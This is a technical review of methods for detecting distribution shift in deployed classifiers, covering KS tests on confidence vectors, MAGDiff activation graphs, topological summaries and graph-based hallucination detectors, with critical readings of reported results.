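The methods so far need a suitable extractor, but a deployed classifier already provides one. Lipton and colleagues proposed running a two-sample test on its outputs, which they call black-box shift detection because it does not require access to the inside of the model. They designed it for label shift. If each class still looks the same, the classifier's response to each class stays the same too, and the frequency of each prediction ŷ depends only on the new class proportions q(y):

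q(ŷ) = sum over classes y of p(ŷ|y) · q(y)

Suppose a pneumonia classifier flags 90% of infected patients and 2% of healthy ones. When 0.1% of patients are infected, it flags about 2.1% of them all. If it suddenly flags 6.4%, solving 0.02 + 0.88r = 0.064 gives an infection rate r of 5%. A test that finds no difference is more informative under label shift, because equal distributions of predictions then imply equal class proportions. This requires that the classifier respond differently to the classes (formally, that its confusion matrix be invertible). A classifier that flags 2% of both groups would flag 2% of patients at any infection rate.

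Rabanser and colleagues applied the idea to the whole confidence vector and to shifts of many kinds. For each class, they use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

Z = largest value over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

F_p(z) is the share of reference inputs for which the classifier gives that class a probability of z or less, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new inputs. If 40% of the reference images and 65% of the new ones have a "cat" probability of at most 0.3, Z is at least 0.25.

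With ten classes there are ten tests. If they were independent and each used a 5% level, at least one would raise a false alarm 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, 0.05/10 = 0.005, and rejects if any p-value is below that. This keeps the total false positive rate at or below 5% even if the tests depend on each other, as they do here because the ten probabilities sum to one. The correction reduces power somewhat. With 1,000 inputs from each data set, the rejection threshold for Z is about 0.061 for one test, 0.077 for ten, and 0.100 for 512, the number of features in a ResNet-18. MAGDiff uses the same procedure but takes its numbers from activation graphs instead of the confidence vector.

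### The 2019 comparison

Rabanser and colleagues compared ways of representing images and ways of testing for shifts on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Besides the noise, rotations and missing classes mentioned earlier, they simulated shifts by moving and enlarging images and by making small adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. They repeated every test on five random splits, with 10 to 10,000 new images. The table gives the share of shifts detected.

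| Representation | Test | 20 images (%) | 200 images (%) | 1,000 images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence vector | KS with Bonferroni | 28 | 51 | 70 |
| Confidence vector | MMD | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Untrained autoencoder (32 features) | KS with Bonferroni | 16 | 41 | 56 |
| Untrained autoencoder (32 features) | MMD | 27 | 45 | 61 |
| Raw pixels | KS with Bonferroni | 15 | 41 | 54 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 15 | 32 | 55 |
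| Predicted class only | Chi-squared | 7 | 22 | 46 |
| Classifier trained to separate the batches | Binomial | 3 | 28 | 51 |

Separate KS tests on the confidence vector did best overall, and the researchers were surprised that such a simple method performed comparably to MMD. Reducing the vector to the predicted class lost much of the information. The trained classifier was nearly useless with 20 images, probably because half of them went into training it.

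Detection rates behind these averages varied widely between shifts. With 50 images, the best method detected strong noise 53% of the time, but even with 10,000 images it detected weak noise only 10% of the time. It detected the removal of one class, a label shift, 7% of the time with 50 images and 70% with 10,000. All the shifts were artificial changes to small images, so the ranking may not hold for other data.

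### What drives a rejection

A p-value does not show what changed. Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST's official training images against its official test images, which should be equivalent, and the test rejected the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution. To see what differed, they used a classifier trained to separate the two sets and looked at the images it most confidently assigned to the test set. Many of these were sixes, which on average lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and centred in the test set.

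*Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (Javanbakhat, Komorowski et al., 2026) traces a rejection to individual inputs by removing them one at a time. An input's influence is the statistic S on all the data minus S without that input. For example, if one feature is 1, 1 and 4 in the first group and 0 for all three inputs in the second, S is 6. Without the 4, S falls to 1.2, so that input's influence is 4.8. Without one of the 1s, S rises to 7.5, so that input's influence is −1.5, because it made the groups look more alike.

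They checked the method on groups of images with a known difference. In one test, the first group had 200 pictures of squares and the second had 40 squares and 160 ellipses. In the second group, the ellipses mostly had positive influence and the squares mostly had negative influence. In another test, on retina photographs of 200 healthy people and 200 people with diabetic eye disease, influence rose with the severity of the disease, and mild cases often had negative influence.

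To find the relevant part of a picture, Javanbakhat and colleagues compute how S would change with each activation A in the last convolutional layer. Averaging these gradients over positions gives one weight α for each unit k, and the map for a picture is

M = ReLU(sum over units k of α_k · A_k)

For brain scans grouped by the volume of the hippocampus, a region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, the maps highlighted the hippocampus and its surroundings. This confirms that the method can recover a difference the researchers had built in. Like the test, the maps can only show differences that the extractor preserves.

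### When a shift does harm

Rabanser and colleagues did not consider the tilted sixes a problem, because they found no sign that the difference hurt the classifier. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles in one half of a full turn and evaluated it on photographs from the other half. The statistical test clearly detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not drop.

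Harmless rejections are common, partly because a network may not use the feature that changed, as with verb tense in the sentence-pair experiment. With enough data, a test also detects differences too small to matter. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations in one feature is as easy to detect with 40,000 inputs in each data set as a shift of 0.2 with 400.

Labels for the new data would show whether the model still performs well on it, but Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that labels are often missing or late. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the inputs that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images.

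Ginsberg and colleagues test whether a shift in the data harms a deployed classifier, without needing labels for the new data. They train additional classifiers to agree with the deployed one on its training data and to disagree with it on the new batch. If the training data determine how the new inputs should be classified, the additional classifiers can't disagree on those inputs without also making mistakes on familiar data. The loss function gives disagreement on the entire batch less weight than agreement on one training example.

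This method trains on the same inputs it tests, which would normally invalidate the result. Ginsberg and colleagues correct for that by training a second group of classifiers to disagree on a fresh batch of familiar data, and they report a shift only if disagreement is significantly more frequent on the batch being tested. They found that the test outperformed earlier methods, particularly with as few as ten new inputs. Easy disagreement is still only a warning, because it shows that the training data do not determine the answers, but the deployed model's answers may still be right.

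Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapted the idea to networks that read a labelled table and predict new rows without retraining. They briefly train the last part of the network to change its predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a few labelled "anchor" rows. On familiar data the two goals conflict and the error on the anchors stays high, so an unusually low error signals a shift. They set the alarm threshold by repeating the procedure on K batches of familiar data, which limits the false positive rate to α + 1/(K + 1), or 6% for α = 0.05 and K = 99.

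On 14 data sets, the method matched or beat 15 other detectors on harmful shifts and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The false positive guarantee does not cover these results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rates using data they knew to be shifted. Their proof that the method detects shifts applies only to extreme ones, and the condition it requires did not hold on any of the ten data sets where they checked it.

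*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) changes the null hypothesis from "the data are the same" to "the model's average error so far has never exceeded its normal level by more than a set tolerance". If a model normally errs on 5% of inputs and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the monitor should raise an alarm only when there is enough evidence that the average error has exceeded 7%.

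A model can also get worse when its inputs have not changed. If doctors adopt a stricter definition of a disease, the same X-rays receive different labels, and no test on X-ray features can detect the change. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that tests for covariate shift assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels, which usually cannot be verified without explicit testing.

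## Activation graphs and the detection of shifted data

MAGDiff, short for Mean Activation Graph Difference, replaces the confidence vector in black-box shift detection with numbers taken from an earlier layer of the network. Arnal and colleagues expected this to help with covariate shift, because each layer can lose information about the input, and a change in the images may barely change the predictions. They did not expect it to help with label shift, because the confidence vector already summarizes what the network has learned about the labels.

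### The graph of one input

The activation graph of a fully connected layer has one node for each sending unit i, one for each receiving unit j, and an edge between every such pair. The edge from i to j has weight W(j,i) · x(i), where W is the layer's weight matrix and x(i) is the activation that unit i sends into the layer. W is the same for every input, but the edge weights change with x. The graph leaves out the layer's bias and nonlinearity. Arnal and colleagues credit Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) with the idea.

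Suppose a layer has two sending and two receiving units, and the rows of W are (1, 2) and (3, 0). The average input for some class is (1, 1), and a new input is (2, 1).

| Edge | W(j,i) | Class average (1, 1) | New input (2, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Frobenius distance between two graphs is the square root of the sum of squared edge differences. Here it is √(1 + 9 + 0 + 0) = √10, or about 3.16.

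### From graphs to a test

MAGDiff starts from a classifier that someone has already trained, and needs no further training.

1. Choose a fully connected layer. For each class, compute the graphs of training images from that class (Arnal and colleagues used 1,000) and average them edge by edge.
2. For each new input, compute its graph and the Frobenius distance to each class's mean graph. With ten classes, this turns every input into ten numbers.
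3. Do the same for a reference batch of familiar inputs.
4. For each class, run a KS test on the two sets of distances. Report a shift if any of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10.

The training images supply only the class averages. The reference batch comes from separate test images, so the tighter clustering of training features does not produce false alarms.

On clean images of handwritten digits, the distances to one class's mean graph have a peak near zero, which comes from the images of that class. When Arnal and colleagues added noise to half the images, the peak shrank. The smaller peak can't explain most of the detections, though. Each class has about a tenth of the digits, so if only that class's images moved, the KS statistic could not exceed about 0.10. With 100 images on each side and ten tests, it has to reach about 0.24 for a detection. The noise must therefore also change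 the distances between images and the mean graphs of other classes.

### What the graph adds to the activations

The edge weights are proportional to x(i), so the mean graph of a class is simply the graph of the class's mean activations, m. The difference on each edge is then W(j,i) · (x(i) − m(i)), and the squared Frobenius distance is

sum over i and j of W(j,i)² (x(i) − m(i))² = sum over i of (x(i) − m(i))² · ‖W(·,i)‖²

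where ‖W(·,i)‖² is the sum of the squares of unit i's outgoing weights. In the example, unit 1 moved by 1 and has outgoing weights 1 and 3, which gives 1 × 10. Unit 2 didn't move and contributes 0 × 4. The total is 10, as before.

This follows algebraically from the definition, so MAGDiff is a distance between ordinary activation vectors in which some units count more than others. It can be computed without building the graphs. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the last layer has 512 × 10 = 5,120 edges per input, but computing the distance takes only the 512 activations and 512 fixed multipliers.

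The multipliers do help in one clear way, by measuring each unit on the scale on which the next layer uses it. A unit that the next layer doesn't use adds nothing to the graph distance. In a ReLU network, we could double unit 1's output and halve its outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes. A plain distance between activations would change, because unit 1 would now differ by 2 instead of 1. The edges would stay at 2 and 6 for the new input and 1 and 3 for the average, so the graph distance would still be √10.

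It is unknown whether the weights improve detection, because Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff only with confidence vectors, not with unweighted distances to the class means. Their results do support testing inner activations.

### What the distances keep that the confidence vector loses

Because the graph keeps each product separate, changes that cancel in the receiving unit's sum still add to the graph distance. If the new input in the example were (2, 0), receiving unit 1 would get 1 more from one sender and 2 less from the other, a net change of −1. The squared change in the layer's sums would be 1 + 9 = 10, while the squared graph distance would be 1 × 10 + 1 × 4 = 14.

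Softmax then discards more information, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the last layer uses two features directly as the logits of two classes, whose average features are (3, 0) and (0, 3). An image with features (3, 0) gets a probability of 0.95 for the first class. If a change in lighting moves its features to (5, 2), the probability is still 0.95, but the distance to the first class's average rises from 0 to 2.8, and the distance to the second's rises from 4.2 to 5.1.

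Subtracting one squared distance from another cancels the squares of x(i) and leaves a weighted sum of the activations, so ten distances are equivalent to nine weighted sums and one measure of overall distance. The ten probabilities also depend only on nine weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, because only differences between logits matter. At the last layer, MAGDiff mainly adds the measure of overall distance.

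Work on detecting single unusual images suggests that the discarded part is useful. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) splits the penultimate activations into directions that strongly affect the classifier's output and directions that barely affect it. In a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, at least 1,048 independent directions leave every logit unchanged. When unfamiliar images were very unlike the training data, the directions that barely affect the output separated them from familiar images better than the full activations did. Zöngür and colleagues propose that training pushes all inputs, including unfamiliar ones, towards the known classes but leaves these directions mostly alone.

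For images closer to the training data, they found that methods that trim or rescale activations did better using only the influential directions. MAGDiff includes both kinds of direction, and its multipliers can't separate them because each direction usually involves many units.

### Results on corrupted images

Arnal and colleagues used five image collections: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Imagenette (ten classes of ImageNet). They corrupted a quarter, half or all of the images with noise, blur, or a random mix of rotation, shifting, zooming and shearing, at six intensities. They repeated each test 1,500 times with fresh batches. The table averages over all these settings.

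| Images in each batch | MAGDiff (% detected) | Confidence vector (% detected) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 27.6 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 24.7 |
| 200 | 54.7 | 35.3 |
| 500 | 71.4 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 80.4 | 59.2 |

With batches of 20 to 500 images, MAGDiff detected more shifts than the confidence vector did with the next larger batch size, which was at least twice as large. The percentages themselves mean little, because Arnal and colleagues chose the shift intensities so that the weakest were almost undetectable for both methods and the strongest were easy to detect. Different intensities would have changed both methods' percentages.

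The gap was widest on MNIST. The next table gives results for batches of 100 images, half of them corrupted, using graphs from the last layer.

| Corruption | Method | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | MAGDiff | 7.2 | 29.3 | 61.9 | 93.3 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Noise | Confidence vector | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 17.6 | 72.3 | 98.9 |
| Blur | MAGDiff | 3.7 | 4.3 | 27.7 | 63.1 | 85.0 | 92.4 |
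| Blur | Confidence vector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Rotation, zoom etc. | MAGDiff | 10.3 | 32.7 | 53.5 | 78.5 | 90.6 | 98.9 |
| Rotation, zoom etc. | Confidence vector | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 11.5 | 37.0 | 86.3 |

The zeros in the confidence-vector rows are somewhat suspicious, because a test with a false positive rate of 5% should reject about 5% of the time even when a shift is too weak to matter. This test almost never did, so its real false positive rate on MNIST was probably close to zero. If so, the two methods were not equally strict, and setting both to the same false positive rate might narrow the gap in detection rates. It is unlikely to close the gap, since with 1,000 images and noise of intensity II, MAGDiff detected the shift 99.9% of the time and the confidence vector 6.1%.

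Blur barely lowered the classifier's accuracy on MNIST, yet MAGDiff detected it reliably at the higher intensities. Arnal and colleagues count this as a strength, because a harmless shift can still be a sign of wrong assumptions or changed conditions. But this sensitivity produces false alarms for someone who only wants a warning when the model gets worse.

MAGDiff's advantage over the confidence vector was smaller on the larger networks but still clear. With 100 CIFAR-10 images, half of them corrupted at intensity IV, MAGDiff detected noise 81.1% of the time against 29.9% for the confidence vector, blur 49.7% against 13.9%, and the rotation mix 16.1% against 6.7%. On Imagenette, with every image blurred at intensity IV, MAGDiff detected the shift 29.3% of the time against 4.5%. The Imagenette results for noise look unreliable because MAGDiff's detection rates are identical at intensities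 IV and VI for all seven batch sizes.

### Which layer to use

The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST end in four fully connected layers, so Arnal and colleagues could compare the last three. The table gives power (in %), averaged over all other settings.

| Data set | Confidence vector | Last layer | Second to last | Third to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.1 | 51.9 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.2 | 44.9 | 47.6 | 53.7 |

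On Fashion-MNIST, MAGDiff did slightly worse than the confidence vector at the last layer and had a clear advantage only at the third layer from the end. Arnal and colleagues suggest that features from further inside the network can be more useful for detecting shifts, which agrees with the earlier observation that the last layers of a classifier discard the most detail about an image. The other three data sets can't be used to test this, because a ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer.

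### What did not help

MAGDiff was no better than the confidence vector at detecting label shift, as Arnal and colleagues had expected. Three variations on the method also brought no improvement:

- **Reordering the distances.** For each image, they sorted the ten distances by the classifier's confidence in each class.
- **Topological summaries.** They replaced the distance with topological uncertainty, a measure of a graph's connected structure, and with variants of it. These took more computation and did not increase power.
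- **Adding the confidence vector.** They ran the tests on the ten distances and ten probabilities together. They blame the unimpressive results on the Bonferroni correction.

The correction probably explains only part of the last result. Going from ten tests to twenty raises the threshold for the KS statistic by only about 6%. If the probabilities had added much information that the distances lacked, they should have offset that increase.

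The spectral norm of a matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, gave almost the same results as the Frobenius norm. A third norm, which uses only the sending unit whose edges changed most in total, had less power but still outperformed the confidence vector in almost all cases. Its lower power would be expected if corruption changes many units slightly.

### How far the results reach

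The classifiers were small, with ResNet-18 the largest, and every data set had ten classes. With 1,000 classes, MAGDiff would run 1,000 KS tests, and the threshold on the KS statistic for batches of 1,000 images would rise from about 0.077 to about 0.103. The shifts were all artificial corruptions. Arnal and colleagues compared MAGDiff only with the confidence vector, and they justify this choice by the vector's good results in the 2019 comparison by Rabanser and colleagues, which had the same limits.

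In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) used medical images to test the broader claim that inner features detect covariate shift better than outputs do. They compared the KS tests on confidence vectors with an MMD test on the last-layer features of several networks, but did not use MAGDiff. They created the shifts by changing the mix of real images, for example the share from each scanner.

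The results followed the pattern that Arnal and colleagues predicted. With 250 mammography exams, tests on the confidence vector detected 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on every set of trained features detected at least 80%. On chest X-rays, tests on the confidence vector detected fewer than 5% of changes in the ratio of men to women. The confidence vector did much better than any of the features when the share of sick patients changed. Roschewitz and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark on retina photographs in which MMD tests were less accurate than tests on the confidence vector, so inner features aren't always better.

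The study by Roschewitz and colleagues raises a doubt about MAGDiff's reliance on the classifier under test. Detection rates depended heavily on which network supplied the features, and they argue that a classifier's own features are biased towards its task. They favour networks trained without labels, whose features describe the image more generally. MAGDiff is defined by its use of the classifier's own weights, so it can't use another network's features without giving those weights up.

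They also found a use for combining the two kinds of test. Their detector runs the KS tests on the classifier's probabilities and one MMD test on the features, and corrects for the total number of tests. If it finds a shift, a second step works out the type:

1. Estimate the proportion of each class in the new batch from the classifier's outputs.
2. Resample the reference batch so that it has the same proportions. If the new batch seems to have 30% sick patients and the reference batch 10%, the resampled batch gets 30%.
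3. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, the class proportions explain the shift.
4. If it remains, the images themselves have changed. The method then repeats the test on the outputs, and if a difference that was there before has gone, it concludes that the proportions changed as well.

The type of shift matters because the remedies differ. Recalibrating the outputs can correct for a change in class proportions, but it may make the model worse if the shift comes from a new scanner.

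### Later uses of the idea

Later work has borrowed from MAGDiff more than it has tested it. *Data Distribution Shifts in (Industrial) Federated Learning as a Privacy Issue* (Brunner and Montuoro, 2024) applies the idea of looking for shifts in a network's inner activations to federated learning, in which several companies train one shared model without showing each other their data. A curious participant can pass the same fixed inputs through each new version of the model and measure how much the activations change. If a competitor's data shift suddenly, for example because the company has started making a new product, the activations may jump.

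In a simplified version with a single model, Brunner and Montuoro raised the share of even digits in the training data from about half to 80%. The activations and the training gradients both showed the change, but the validation error did not. Later layers generally reacted more strongly than earlier ones, the reverse of what Arnal and colleagues found. However, Brunner and Montuoro changed the proportions of the labels, and the last layers represent labels most directly, whereas Arnal and colleagues changed the look of the images.

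Yeh and Yang (2025), in *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, kept the graphs but summarised them by their connected structure, and they report no comparison with MAGDiff. Mougan et al. (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, compare explanations of a model's predictions instead of its inputs or activations, and report that this detects changes in the model's behaviour more sensitively. In their tests on aerial photographs, Almansour and Tonguz gave the detectors the unweighted activations from just before the classification layer, which MAGDiff reweights when it uses the last layer.

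### Graphs of language models

Research on how language models reach their answers uses the same rule for edges. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces parts of a language model with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate those parts using only a few of its very many units at a time. Many of these units respond to a recognisable concept. The edge from one unit to another is the first unit's activation times the weight between them, and the resulting attribution graph spans all layers and all tokens of a prompt.

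MAGDiff's algebraic shortcut does not carry over to attribution graphs because it requires W to be the same for every input. In an attribution graph, the weight between two units also depends on which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it can change with the prompt. Two prompts could activate the same two units equally strongly and still have different edges between them. Attribution graphs can therefore contain information that the activations of the sending units lack.

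In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) used such graphs to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. For each reasoning step, they built a graph, kept its most influential parts, and described it with a fixed list of numbers, such as how many units were active, how strongly they were active, and how densely they were connected. They then trained a classifier on these numbers, using steps labelled correct or incorrect.

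The detector's AUROC on arithmetic problems was 0.92, against 0.76 for the best competing method and 0.54 for a simple probe on the model's average activations. On GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems, its AUROC was 0.70, against 0.63 for the best competing method. To catch 95% of the mistakes on GSM8K, the detector would also have to flag 80% of the correct steps.

The classifier also learned patterns that were specific to each task. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and after training on true-or-false logic problems it scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks at once restored the score to 0.71. Unlike MAGDiff, a detector of this type needs labelled mistakes from the tasks it will be used on.

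Zhao and colleagues then removed one group of features at a time to see which the classifier relied on. On arithmetic, removing the strength and influence of individual units lowered the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.883, while removing the measures of the graph's shape lowered it only to 0.909. The classifier again relied mostly on how active the units were and less on how they were connected. Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally demanding for routine checking and present it as a research tool. In one arithmetic problem, the model multiplied too early, and they used the graph to identify a single unit associated with multiplication. When they set that unit to zero, the model did the addition first and got the right answer.

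## Summarising activation graphs by their connected structure

MAGDiff compares activation graphs edge by edge. Persistent homology, a method from topology, instead describes how the parts of a graph connect as one adds edges from strongest to weakest.

### Adding edges from strongest to weakest

For one layer of a network and one input, the procedure is:

1. Replace each edge weight with its absolute value, so that a strong negative signal counts as much as a strong positive one.
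2. Start with the units and no edges, so that each unit is a separate piece.
3. Add the edges one at a time, strongest first. If an edge joins two separate pieces, record its weight. If both its ends already belong to the same piece, it only closes a loop, so record nothing.
4. Stop when all the units form one piece.

The recorded edges form the graph's maximum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects every unit without a loop and has the largest total weight. Their sorted weights are called a persistence diagram.

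Suppose the layer from the last section, whose weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), receives a new input (3, 1). The edges then have weights 9 (sender 1 to receiver 2), 3 (sender 1 to receiver 1), 2 (sender 2 to receiver 1) and 0 (sender 2 to receiver 2). When they are added from heaviest to lightest, each of the first three joins two separate pieces and the last closes a loop, so the list is 9, 3, 2. The class average (1, 1) gives the list 3, 2, 1.

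Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, measure the distance between two lists by pairing entries by position, averaging the squared differences and taking the square root. Here that gives √((36 + 1 + 1)/3), or about 3.56.

The list is much shorter than the graph. The last layer of a ResNet-18 with ten classes has 5,120 edges, but its spanning tree has only 512 + 10 − 1 = 521.

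### What sorting loses

The list does not record which units each weight connects. In the example, the second number comes from the edge between sender 1 and receiver 1 for the new input, but from the edge between sender 2 and receiver 1 for the class average. The distance therefore compares two different edges.

Two different activation graphs can have the same list. Suppose the rows of the weight matrix are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The input (3, 1) mostly activates the first sender and (1, 3) mostly activates the second, but both give the list 6, 3, 2. The distance between the lists is 0, while the Frobenius distance between the graphs is √40 ≈ 6.3. If the network separates two classes by which of these units is more active, the list can't distinguish them.

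### Subgraphs and adversarial images

Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, wanted to detect adversarial images given to a small MNIST classifier. They pointed out that different parts of a network can produce similar diagrams, so they kept the edges themselves. They joined all the classifier's layers into one graph and kept the strongest 1% of edges in each layer. They then kept the connected pieces whose lifetime exceeded a threshold, where a piece's lifetime is the difference between the edge weight at which it appears and the weight at which it merges into another piece.

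One detector records which units appear most often in these subgraphs for each class. It flags an image whose subgraph most resembles a class other than the one the network predicted. On 450 adversarial and 450 ordinary images, it was right 86.4% of the time at its best threshold. A simpler detector, which flags images whose subgraph has unusually many edges, was right 96.9% of the time. For stronger attacks, which make the network assign high confidence to the wrong class, the first detector was right 92.5% of the time and the simpler one 98.4%.

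The edge counts worked only near one lifetime threshold. When Gebhart and Schrater lowered it from 0.1 to 0.05, accuracy fell to 81.6% and the detector missed 158 of the 450 adversarial images. They compared thresholds on the test images, so 96.9% is probably optimistic. They could not imagine an attack that would evade the method, but did not try to build one.

Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a classifier to predict an image's class from its subgraph alone. On images of digits and clothing, it was right 80% to 89% of the time, compared with 80% to 98% for the networks themselves. They then tested it on 2,000 adversarial images for each network, all of which the network had misclassified, and it identified the true class of 70% to 83% of them.

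Depending on the network, between 80% and 100% of adversarial images produced more edges than the originals. Most of the extra edges were not ones that ordinary images of the target class produce, as would be expected if the attacks worked by imitating that class. Gebhart and colleagues conclude that an attack alters the structure that the original image activates, and that the change grows as it passes through later layers.

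This classifier depends on which edges are present, and sorting removes that information. The experiment also does not show that the graphs are needed, because Gebhart and colleagues did not train a classifier on the plain activations for comparison.

### Topological uncertainty

Lacombe and colleagues went back to sorted lists, which take less storage and are easy to average. They define the topological uncertainty of an input x as

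TU(x) = average over layers of Dist(list of x, average list of the predicted class)

The average list is the mean of the lists for training inputs that the network assigned to the same class as x. Averaging the lists is different from taking the list of the average input. With the weight matrix of the first example, the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the lists 6, 2, 0 and 4, 0, 0, which average to 5, 1, 0. The average of the two inputs, (1, 1), has the list 3, 2, 1.

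They tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, and compared it with the network's confidence in its prediction.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, topological uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.583 | 0.947 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.549 | 0.864 |
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 0.272 | 0.882 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.276 | 0.658 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.326 | 0.573 |

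The confidence baseline is very weak. Its AUROC of 0.276 means the network was usually more confident on house numbers than on familiar images. Reversing the score would give 0.724, better than topological uncertainty, but nobody could know in advance to reverse it. On textures, topological uncertainty was barely better than guessing.

The score can also help choose a model when there are no labels. Lacombe and colleagues trained 45 networks, each to tell two digits apart, and gave them images of an unknown pair. The five networks with the lowest average uncertainty were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than the five with the highest. Ranking the networks by confidence instead gave a gap of 6.6 points.

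Neither experiment included a distance between plain activations, and in the MAGDiff tests topological uncertainty had no more power than the edge-by-edge distance.

### Networks with uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, so drawing the weights repeatedly gives many slightly different ordinary networks. Yeh and Yang run an input through 30 such networks, compute the sorted lists, and take the variance of the lists at each layer. Their score, predictive topological uncertainty (pTU), is the average of these variances over the layers.

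If two draws give the lists 9, 3, 2 and 7, 3, 2, the average list is 8, 3, 2 and the variance is 1/3. The score measures how differently the sampled networks respond to an input, so an unfamiliar input that they all process similarly would get a low score.

Their stability theorem bounds how far the scores can move when the data change:

W(pTU(X), pTU(Y)) ≤ C · W(X, Y)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. X and Y are inputs from the two data sets, and C depends on the network and the range of the data. The theorem assumes that the nonlinearity never stretches distances, that the data are bounded, and that the weight distribution is approximately normal. Under these assumptions, a small change in the data cannot cause a large change in the scores, but two very different data sets could still have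 the same scores.

To test significance, Yeh and Yang compute pTU for every input in two batches, measure the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, and shuffle the batch labels to get a p-value. They used small fully connected networks and 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images. All nine comparisons between different data sets gave p-values below 0.05. The three comparisons of a data set with itself did not, though Fashion-MNIST came close at 0.053, which can easily happen by chance. Yeh and Yang count CIFAR-10 as undetected by the network trained on house numbers, but their p-value for it is 0.026.

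They measured power by adding noise to Fashion-MNIST images and raising the noise's average brightness in steps from 0 to 0.5, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They ran the test 100 times at each step, and the share of rejections rose with the brightness. Each estimated share has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Training the network on slightly noisy images made it less sensitive to the shift. The experiment included no other test, so it does not show whether the topological score has more power than an MMD test on the same network's activations.

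### Attention as a graph

Researchers build another kind of graph from language models by treating tokens as nodes and attention weights as edges. Each layer has several parallel attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and every earlier one. These weights sum to one and determine how much information the token takes from each position.

Ignoring which node is which loses less information when the nodes are tokens than when they are units. Unit 7 of a layer is the same unit for every input, but the seventh token of a text can be any word. Texts also differ in length, so a detector needs a summary that does not depend on the number of nodes.

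Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026), in *HalluZig*, use such a summary to detect hallucinations, which are confident statements that are false or unsupported. They average the heads in each layer and keep the strongest 10% of edges. Since every layer has the same tokens, they follow loops instead of separate pieces. Between layers, they add the new layer's edges, then remove those that only the old layer had. Suppose layer 1 connects A–B, B–C and C–A, and layer 2 connects A–B, B–C and C–D. The loop A–B–C survives when C–D is added but ends when C–A is removed.

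Each loop is described by the layers where it appears and ends. Samaga and colleagues drop loops that last fewer than five layers, draw the rest as a 32-by-32-pixel image, and train a classifier on these images. They expected true statements to produce stable loops and hallucinations to produce short-lived ones.

HalluZig's AUROC was 0.82 to 0.83 for three models on texts that people had checked for errors, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for an earlier attention score. But these are the best of several runs with different random seeds, and the average over five runs was 0.79. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/92, which suggests a test set of only 92 texts. HalluZig also needs labelled examples to learn from, unlike the earlier score, which needs no training.

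HalluZig had mixed results against a stronger competitor, a classifier trained on the eigenvalues of the attention graphs. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HalluZig averaged 0.659 with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.589 for the classifier. On NQ-Open, which contains questions people typed into Google, it averaged 0.683, compared with 0.748 for the classifier.

### Bottlenecks and curvature

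Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, looked for places where information from many tokens has to pass through one connection. They measured this with Forman–Ricci curvature, which for an edge between tokens u and v is

F(u, v) = d(u) + d(v) − penalty

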